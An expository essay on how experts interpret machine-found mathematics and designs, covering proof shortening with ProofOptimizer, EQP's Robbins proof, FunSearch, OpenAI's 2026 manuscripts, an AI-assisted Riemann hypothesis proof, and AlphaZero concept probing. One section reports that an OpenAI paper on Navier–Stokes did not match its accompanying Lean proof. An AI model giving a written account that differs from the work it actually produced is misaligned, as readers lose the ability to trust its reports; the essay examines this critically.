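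They then compared the full texts for 17 proofs from a calculus textbook with the book's own versions, and scored whether each text covered the key points. Summarising from the inside out scored 0.86 out of 1, and giving the model all the steps at once scored 0.83. More importantly, four of the 17 texts written without the structure contained reasoning that was not in the formal proof or had serious gaps in their logic, whereas none of the texts written with it strayed significantly from the formal proof.

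The generated text for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes is pleasant to read. It begins the proof with "Consider the number $n! + 1$", where $n!$ is the product of all whole numbers up to $n$, and correctly shows that the smallest prime factor of this number is at least $n$. It does not explain why anyone would consider that number. A teacher might first say that we need a number that no prime up to $n$ divides. Every such prime divides $n!$, so dividing $n! + 1$ by it leaves a remainder of 1. The formal proof doesn't contain that motivation. A language model can supply it from what people have written about this famous theorem, but for a new proof it would have to work out the motivation itself.

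Lean can check the formal proof but not the English, so people have to check the English, which is easier for 17 textbook proofs than for a proof of 4,000 lines. Miller made a similar objection to using language models for this task, since better training makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. He conceded that the models' logic had improved a great deal. As a compromise, he suggested letting a model choose only the style, not what the text asserts.

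### Is a shorter proof a clearer one?

Some solvers' proofs are so long that translating them into English would help little. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 4,357-line proof by the solver Seed-Prover of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is 16 times as long as the informal version. The paper attributes such lengths to training that rewards solvers only for correct proofs, so nothing discourages pointless steps.

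ProofOptimizer shortens Lean proofs automatically. An ordinary program first deletes tactics that have no effect. A language model with 7 billion parameters then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects those that fail, and the process starts again from the shortest one that passes. Gu and colleagues trained the model without any human examples of shortening. In one version of the training, the reward for turning a proof $x$ into a valid proof $y$ that is no longer is the fraction saved,

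$$R = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|},$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens (words and symbols of Lean code) in $x$. An invalid or longer proof earns nothing.

| Proofs | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, school competitions (average of 194) | 334 | 75 | 88% |
| PutnamBench, university competition (average of 75) | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| IMO 2025, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% |
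| IMO 2025, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% |
| IMO 2025, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% |
| IMO 2025, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% |

The first two percentages are averages over individual proofs. They are larger than the fall in average length because long proofs were harder to shorten. After the cut, the proof of IMO problem 1 would still be about nine times as long as the informal version, if characters shrink at the same rate as tokens.

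Shortened formal proofs are much easier to check than English text, because Lean confirms that each one still proves the same theorem, so nobody needs to trust the language model. Lean doesn't check that the argument is the same, and sometimes it isn't. Gu and colleagues found that the model sometimes replaced an efficient argument with a command that tries every possible value in a range. The new proof is shorter on the page, but the computer does more work and the reader learns less, as with the enormous case split for Pythagorean triples. When they minimised a measure of checking time instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared and the results were only slightly longer.

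Deleting steps that do nothing surely helps a reader, and Gu and colleagues found many such steps in the original proofs. There is little evidence that other kinds of shortening help, because their experiments measure length, checking time and usefulness as training data, not whether people follow the shorter proofs more easily. A model trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals, but that is weak evidence about human readers. The method works with any measure of simplicity that a program can compute, but nobody has a formula for how clear a proof is.

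The theorem about even numbers shows that a short proof can be unclear. Mathlib already contains the theorem as `Even.add`, so the shortest Lean proof is a single line that cites it and gives no argument. The argument is in the library's proof of `Even.add`, which supplies the sum of the two halves, again without giving a reason.

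## How have experts come to understand machine-found proofs and designs?

Fixed rules can translate every step of a formal proof into English, but they can't identify the step that matters. So far, people have mostly had to work that out themselves. They were usually specialists who could not have produced the proof or design, and how well they understood it depended a lot on whether they could change it and see what happened.

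### The Robbins problem

The conjecture that the program EQP proved in 1996 concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write $+$ for "or" and $n$ for "not", assume that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and add one equation:

$$n\big(n(x+y) + n(x+n(y))\big) = x.$$

Ordinary logic obeys this equation. If $x$ is true, then both $x+y$ and $x+n(y)$ are true, their negations are false, and the whole left side is true. If $x$ is false, the two inner sums are $y$ and $n(y)$, so one of their negations is true and the left side is false. Herbert Robbins asked whether, conversely, every system that obeys this one equation also obeys all the other laws of Boolean algebra.

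According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), mathematicians could not build an intuition for Robbins algebras by comparing cases, because the only known example was also Boolean.

People did an important part of the work before the computer started. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes Winker's 1992 proof, done without computer help, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements $x$ and $y$ with $x + y = x$. Every Boolean algebra has such a pair, because adding "false" to anything changes nothing. The open question was whether Robbins's equation guarantees such a pair, and EQP derived that it does. EQP's output answers the original question only for someone who knows Winker's lemma.

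EQP gave its author, William McCune, a chain of equations, each of which followed from earlier ones by substitution. Bernd Dahn reworked the proof by hand in 1998 to make it easier to read. Louis Kauffman drew a box around an expression instead of writing $n(\ldots)$, which turned the deeply nested formulas into nested boxes that he could take in at a glance. Neither needed special tools, because anyone can check one substitution at a time.

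With their versions, a mathematician can follow how the equations lead to the pair, but why anyone would have tried those equations is much less clear. Ganesalingam and Gowers suggest thinking of the proof as one of a vast number of sequences of statements, which a program searches for one that ends in the right way. They argue that human methods reach only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so it is not surprising that a machine found the proof first. If they are right, EQP's proof may not contain a guiding idea for a rewriter to recover.

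### Reading a symmetry off a program

Some solvers return a program that builds the answer, so people can study the program as well as the answer. The best-known is FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It prompts a language model to write short programs, runs them, scores the results, and feeds the best programs back to the model as a starting point for new ones.

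One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where each point has $n$ coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around from 2 to 0. (In the card game Set, where each card is a point with four coordinates, a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set.) Each FunSearch program assigned every point a priority, and a fixed routine went through the points from highest priority to lowest, adding each one that did not complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a cap set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

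A mathematician could learn very little from a list of 512 points, but the programs were short enough to read. The researchers looked at one that built an *admissible set*, a smaller object from which mathematicians assemble cap sets in very high dimensions. They noticed that the program treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within a group did not change the priority, a symmetry that nobody had asked for.

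They then required the symmetry in the next search, which left far fewer possibilities and let FunSearch handle larger cases. Mathematicians measure progress here by a number $c$ such that cap sets in high dimension $n$ can reach a size of about $c^n$. The 512 points in eight dimensions show only that $c$ is at least $512^{1/8} \approx 2.18$. The best previous lower bound was 2.2180, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. Because $c$ is raised to the power $n$, this small increase guarantees much larger cap sets when $n$ is large enough.

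The second search also tested the explanation. If the symmetry had been an accident of one program, requiring it would probably have made the results worse. The search succeeded, which shows that good symmetric solutions exist, but it doesn't show that the first program did well because of the symmetry. It also left unexplained why large admissible sets should have this symmetry.

Later systems, such as AlphaEvolve (2025), applied the same kind of search to many constructions in combinatorics and analysis. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), these systems work best when the goal is a number that a program can compute. Having such a goal also makes it easy for people to experiment with the results.

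Liu's history gives no similar account of people reading a program to understand a later construction. In August 2026, three people working with the language model Claude announced Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check the smallest, which has 668 rows, almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Four other mathematicians later analysed the structure of the matrices.

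### Detectors that looked like a mess

A physical design usually has no program to read. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a search algorithm to design detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two arms several kilometres long, and recombine them to see whether the arms have changed length. The algorithm started from a large grid of possible lasers and mirrors and adjusted their properties in a simulation to make the detector as sensitive as possible.

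In 2025 the three physicists published 50 designs that outperform a planned, human-designed detector in simulation. For each design, the algorithm had returned a layout and a curve showing its sensitivity at each frequency, but no explanation of why it worked. Adhikari has described the raw layouts as a mess that no person would have drawn.

The physicists could, however, run the simulator themselves. They removed components from designs and checked whether the sensitivity held up, until they had something simple enough to reason about. In one design, the algorithm had added a ring about three kilometres long between the main arms and the sensor that reads out the light, so that the light circulated there before reaching the sensor. The team took months to work out why this helped, eventually connecting it with a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades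 earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment.

The explanation came partly from the simulator and partly from knowing the literature. Someone without a background in quantum noise could have removed the same parts and still not known what the ring was for. The team explained the ideas behind only some of the designs and published the whole collection so that other physicists could study the rest. None of the designs exists as a working detector, so the explanations are only as reliable as the simulation.

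### The 722 manuscripts

Language models write their mathematics in prose, which has sometimes made it easier to explain. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among $n$ points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than $n$. The model's counterexample came from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians checked the argument and explained it in writing. Liu reports that many mathematicians thought the method new enough for a top journal.

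On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42%. Only ten come with the prompt and a shortened summary of what the model tried, so there is little evidence of how it solved the rest.

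Many mathematicians could not read OpenAI's manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the manuscripts unreadable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data.

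One reason may be that AI proofs are built differently. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof relies on. Across different models and prompts, AI proofs resembled one another almost twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and the gap was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs. The comparison doesn't measure readability, but a specialist who expects a proof to go through certain familiar results will have a harder time with one that doesn't.

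A result can also be useful to someone who doesn't understand it. According to a summary in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof even now. If the theorem is right, he can cite it much as an engineer uses a verified chip, but he can't apply its method elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks most of the value lies in reusing methods this way. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 families could use them for all sorts of new things.

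A reader who gets stuck also can't easily tell whether the proof is hard or wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Liu checked 11 of the preprints with an error-finding program he helped build and reports mistakes in every one, though a mistake need not be fatal.

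### Rewriting the proof

Some mathematicians have nevertheless made AI-found proofs usable by people. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) presents a proof that its author obtained with ChatGPT in October. He credits the central part entirely to GPT-6 Astra and rewrote it to make it easier to understand. He could do this partly because he already knew a lot about the problem. Earlier in the year he had found a lower bound that was essential for guessing the statement of the theorem. The model did not find that bound when he asked about specific cases, though it could prove it once he stated it.

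The main ideas in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The author rewrote the definitions, lemma statements and proofs while checking them, with help from another model. Here explaining and verifying were largely the same job, since putting an argument into your own words is a good way to find out whether you have followed it.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, took a less demanding approach to 38 of OpenAI's families. For each, he extracted the lemmas and constructions that seemed new, separated them from established tools, and listed what they resembled in earlier work. Readers get an idea of what a paper contains without reconstructing the whole argument. Xie left the correctness of the extracted pieces for later study, but he applied one lemma to a different problem, about the size of circuits.

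The most thorough attempts to understand a machine-found result concern the *Riemann zeta function*, which extends the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \ldots$ to almost all complex numbers $s$. Its zeros, the values of $s$ where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says it is always exactly 1/2. Before October nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. OpenAI's model then produced a claimed 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because these zeros lie symmetrically about 1/2, the proof would also rule out real parts below 1/8.

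OpenAI had people edit this write-up for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and other mathematicians soon began changing parts of the argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) restates the proof, then varies two length parameters to get a better bound than 7/8, with Lean proofs of the new conclusions. For *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the author used AI to read and understand OpenAI's framework, then had the idea of keeping a factor that the original proof gave up in one estimate. This refinement depends on steps in the original proof that the author did not verify independently.

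Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, went further and replaced the central object in order to get a shorter and more readable proof. OpenAI's argument uses cubic Gauss sums, sums of complex numbers built from cube roots of 1, and a number system that contains $\sqrt{-3}$. Ji uses fourth roots of 1 and the Gaussian integers, numbers such as $2 + 3i$. These have a zeta function of their own, which factors as

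$$\zeta_{\mathbb{Q}(i)}(s) = \zeta(s)\, L(s, \chi_{-4}).$$

The second factor is always finite, so the product is zero wherever $\zeta(s)$ is zero. Ruling out zeros of the product therefore rules out zeros of $\zeta$. Ji shortens the proof in several ways. One term that would otherwise need its own estimate vanishes because its angular factor averages to zero around a circle. He also cites an existing theorem instead of deriving one, and treats a single function instead of a whole family.

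Ji's result is much weaker than OpenAI's. It rules out zeros only above 599/600, a strip 75 times narrower. But if his proof is right, it shows something the original could not, that a strip without zeros does not require the special number system in OpenAI's proof. The width of the strip may still depend on that number system.

### When the paper and the proof differ

A readable paper may not make the same argument as the checked proof released with it. In September OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution consisted of a 166-page paper and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match what the paper says.

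Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studies the paper may learn a valid argument, but Lean hasn't checked that argument, and the mathematician learns nothing about the one Lean did check. The explanation of 17 × 23 by squares has the same problem, but here readers also can't be sure that the explanation is correct.

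### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalisation of it, that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note without a conventional paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

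Strong evidence supports the theorem. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker on everything the theorems depend on. He found no errors. The Lean community also certified that the code proves the hypothesis as Mathlib states it.

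Nobody understands the whole proof, apparently not even Alpöge. According to a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge says he set the direction of the research, but that Claude was far ahead of him mathematically in the final stage and the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand. He now wants to understand the argument as a whole and put it into a readable form.

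Within two days, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It covers only the original hypothesis, which it derives from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but leaves it unproved, because it proves none of the thirteen outright. It does work through the simplest case in full.

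This is an unusual kind of partial explanation. A number theorist can follow the top level of the argument, see exactly which statements it depends on, and hope that the Lean code establishes the rest. Someone still has to match each of the thirteen hypotheses to a statement proved in the code.

The code may also be longer than it needs to be. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Compressing a proof does not by itself make it clear, as the shortened competition proofs showed, but a group of specialists could at least divide up 76,000 lines.

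There is some reason to expect that people will come to understand the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. The vocabulary for understanding it therefore already exists. It is also far too early to conclude that people can't understand it, since the Robbins proof was much shorter and Dahn's readable version still came two years after EQP's.

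### Changing the answer and trying again

In most of the successes here, experts removed a component, imposed a pattern or moved a parameter, and looked at how the result changed. This works best when a program can score the altered answer. The physicists could delete a mirror and see from the new sensitivity curve how much that mirror mattered. The FunSearch researchers could add a symmetry and see whether the bound improved.

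Formal proofs give much less feedback, because Lean only accepts or rejects an altered proof. To learn what a lemma contributes, a mathematician has to change the argument and then repair it, as Ji did, and the repair may take almost as much skill as ordinary research in the field.

The explainers were all experienced in their fields. Winker had spent years on the Robbins problem, and only physicists who knew the theory of quantum noise could recognise the ring. They could not search through enough possibilities to find the answers themselves, but that is a much narrower limitation than a general lack of ability.

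The 2026 cases are harder to interpret because many of the explainers had AI help. *Amplified moments* draws on an AI-assisted reading of OpenAI's proof, and Rubinstein used three AI systems, including a version of the model that had found the proof he was explaining. These cases show that experts with strong models can begin to understand such proofs within weeks, but not how far the same experts would have got alone or with a model much weaker than the solver.

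## What have people learned from superhuman game programs?

Chess players can have an engine evaluate any position they set up, much as the physicists who studied machine-made detectors could remove a mirror and run their simulator again. Most of what people have learned from engines has come from having them evaluate one position at a time. Researchers can also measure learning in chess by giving players new positions and comparing their moves with the engine's. In a more ambitious project, researchers at Google DeepMind looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked, tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world, and measured the results this way.

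### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its internal state might have had nothing in common with the way people think about chess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tests this with a method called linear probing. Suppose the researchers want to know whether the network represents the *bishop pair*, the advantage of still having both bishops. A few lines of code can read this off the board. They run the network on many positions, record the numbers in one of its layers, and fit a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the answer:

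$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b.$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the numbers in the layer, and the fitting adjusts the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and the constant $b$. For yes-or-no concepts, another function turns the sum into a probability. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero. If the sum also predicts well for positions not used in the fitting, the layer contains the concept in an easily readable form.

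The researchers fitted probes for 116 concepts that they had programmed themselves and for the named terms in Stockfish's evaluation. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, and repeated this for every layer and many stages of AlphaZero's training. To measure how much training had added, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value for a position using only the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. By about step 128,000, the pieces' weights had settled near the values beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

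Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the research, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000, and Kramnik put this down to a better sense of what the pieces are worth. He thought the next version improved mainly in judging king safety. The probes also detected knowledge of material before knowledge of king safety.

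Finding a concept in AlphaZero's internal state with a probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that probes measure only correlation. For example, a probe can recover Stockfish's material imbalance term from the early layers, but not from the last layer of the network's main body, and the term has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value. The network computes something close to the concept but apparently doesn't go on to use it.

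Some of the probes' errors were also informative. Among the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was most wrong, 12 had estimates that were too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen was about to be captured. Stockfish's evaluation function ignores such threats because a separate part of the program looks ahead at exchanges. AlphaZero's network seems to include some of that lookahead in its internal state, so a mismatch with a human-made concept can mean that the network has the more useful version.

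For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network. The researchers suggest that later layers either select the move or compute features that nobody had written a probe for. They also used a method that finds recurring patterns without human labels, but could not explain most of those it found in the later layers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without any search. They probed it for six strategic themes, such as knight outposts (squares from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away). Their best probes recognised the themes about 80% to 85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer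 15 of 18, where guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the network's deeper representations are "alien". That may be true, but layers close to the output may simply drop information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They take this as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. But they had fitted these probes to ordinary chess, which may explain part of the drop. Probes fitted only to Chess960 did about as badly, though they had just 40 positions per theme to learn from.

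### Ideas without names

Probes can show that AlphaZero shares some human ideas, but they can't reveal new ones, because a probe can find only what someone has already named and programmed. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) therefore does not use human labels. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

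Schut and colleagues define a *concept* as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a direction in the network's internal state, written as a list of weights $v$ much like those of a probe. A probe needs a label for each position showing whether the concept is present. They got these labels from AlphaZero's own search, by comparing the line of play it chose with lines it considered and rejected.

They began with positions likely to involve something difficult. From 1,308 games AlphaZero played against itself, they selected 3,974 positions in which the final version and an earlier one, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, the final version would score only about 0.61 points per game against the earlier one, so the earlier version was already extremely strong and the difference between them was something AlphaZero learned late.

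In each position they ran the search and took the line that AlphaZero chose. They then took a worse line from the same search, one that AlphaZero had valued at least 0.2 lower (on the scale from −1 to +1) or visited at least 10% less often. These thresholds remove cases where the choice was more or less arbitrary. They assume that the chosen line was better because it contained more of some concept, or in other cases because it avoided one. For the first kind, they solve this problem:

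$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

In this formula, $z_t^{+}$ is the internal state after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the internal state at the same point in the worse line. Both lines are $T$ moves long, where $T$ is 5 or 10. As in the probe, $v \cdot z$ is a weighted sum. The norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and making it small tends to produce a vector that is mostly zeros. When a line was chosen to avoid a concept, the inequality is reversed.

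As written, the problem has a useless solution, since $v = 0$ satisfies every inequality. A working version has to demand some minimum difference, such as 1. To see how it works, imagine an internal state of only three numbers. After one move it is (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) in the worse line. After two moves it is (3, 4, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The constraints are then

$$4v_2 - 2v_3 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v_1 + 2v_2 \ge 1,$$

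and the solution with the smallest total is $v = (0, 0.5, 0)$. The method has picked out the second number as the one that separates good play from bad.

The AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 numbers, and a single pair of lines gives at most ten inequalities. A great many vectors satisfy those inequalities, and most of them have nothing to do with why AlphaZero preferred the line. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse lines that branch off later, for instance after the first or second move of the chosen line. This rules out some vectors but still leaves far more unknowns than constraints, so further tests are needed to show whether a vector means anything.

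They checked the method on concepts that people already know. Vectors for themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles satisfied the inequalities in 92% of new cases, and vectors for the parts of Stockfish's evaluation did so in 76%. When they pushed AlphaZero's internal state in the direction of a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the direction affects the move. But they report this experiment only for concepts with human names, so it doesn't show that the new vectors affect AlphaZero's moves.

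### Discarding most of the candidates

Many of the vectors would have represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

The first one tests whether another network can learn the concept. They collect *prototypes*, which are positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher along $v$ than a worse line at every step. Then they choose a "student", the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. They train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and test whether it picks the same moves as the final version on the rest.

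Any student would probably improve after lessons from a stronger player, so, for comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did much better than these on the concept's test positions. They also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit was general chess ability. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept's positions as it otherwise would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

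This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing a student, so many concepts may have been removed because earlier versions of AlphaZero already agreed too often with the final one, rather than because teaching failed. The students also have the same design as the teacher and share most of its training history, so a concept that one version can teach another may still be hard for a person.

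The second filter is meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and on the same number from its own games. For each set, they found a list of basic directions, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, from which they could rebuild the internal states. They then tried to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ directions of each list. The novelty score is the difference between the errors:

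$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AlphaZero}}\Big\|^2.$$

A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than directions from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters.

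"Novel" therefore has a narrow meaning here. The score depends on which positions come up in grandmaster games, so a concept can count as novel even if grandmasters know it, because their opponents rarely allow them to play it. A concept also passes if it fits AlphaZero's games only slightly better than the human games. The evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra is real but modest. They span 8,269 independent directions in this layer, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by the human games.

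### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles, each a prototype position with AlphaZero's move as the solution. They removed positions with a known solution, positions where AlphaZero's evaluation changed abruptly along the line, and positions where the earlier, weaker version would have played the same move. They did not require the best move to be much better than the alternatives, because they thought this would leave mostly tactical puzzles and lose the interesting strategic ones.

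The players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. The study had three phases, which they completed at home:

- In the first, each player had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and to write down their reasoning.
- In the second, they had an hour to study the same positions with AlphaZero's move, its main line and a few alternatives.
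- In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described any concept to them. If a player found AlphaZero's move but gave wrong reasons for it, the researchers marked the answer wrong.

The 2023 version gives the scores as percentages, with totals of 36, 36, 36 and 48 puzzles. Those totals count all three phases, so each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, and the percentages correspond to these counts:

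| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The counts in the journal version match, with one exception. Schut and colleagues give grandmaster 4's final score as 7 of 15, which would make the total 24 of 51, but they still report an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

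### A bishop that takes two moves

One puzzle from the study shows what a player could learn this way. Chess players name each square by a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8, so "9.Bg5" means that on move 9 White's bishop goes to g5. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that brings the bishop into play, while AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5. If Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

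White loses no time by doing this, because White has made one extra move with the bishop and Black has made one with the pawn, so it is Black's turn in either case. The two positions are identical except that White has in effect made Black move the pawn to h6.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave two reasons why this helps White. Black would normally like to attack with the f-pawn, but that is now less effective. The pawn on h6 is also a "hook" that White can challenge by advancing a pawn to g5, opening a path towards Black's king.

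Schut and colleagues emphasise something else. In one line, after the bishop retreats to e3, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and Black attacks White's queen by moving another knight to g4. White ignores the attack and captures that knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen, which players count as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. This normally loses, but with Black's pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better. If White plays 9.Be3 at once and the same moves follow with the pawn still on h7, White has a losing position.

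The comparison is a good example of testing an explanation by editing the position. It shows that the pawn's square matters a great deal in this line, but not whether the queen sacrifice was AlphaZero's reason for 9.Bg5. The grandmaster's comment doesn't mention the sacrifice, and it doesn't appear in the main lines that Schut and colleagues print with the puzzle, in which Black exchanges knights immediately. Both explanations may be true, and either could teach a player something. To find out which matters more to AlphaZero, one could change the position so that Black cannot advance the f-pawn and see whether AlphaZero still prefers 9.Bg5.

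The concept is also hard to identify. Another puzzle from the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which stops Black's knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. A club player could say the same about many good moves, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples share.

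A graph meant to clarify the concept links it to concepts people have named, most strongly to space (control of territory) and recapture. But the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a single link is only weak evidence of what the concept means. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

### Did they learn the concepts?

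All four players improved, and together they solved nearly twice as many puzzles after the lesson as before. Something seems to have changed, but the study can't distinguish between several possible explanations.

The most serious problem is that there was no control group. Before the lesson, the players had to guess what sort of puzzle they were looking at, but by the end of it they had seen 12 or 16 positions in which the answer was often a slow or surprising move. A player who learned to distrust the natural move, but nothing about the individual concepts, might also have done better in the last phase.

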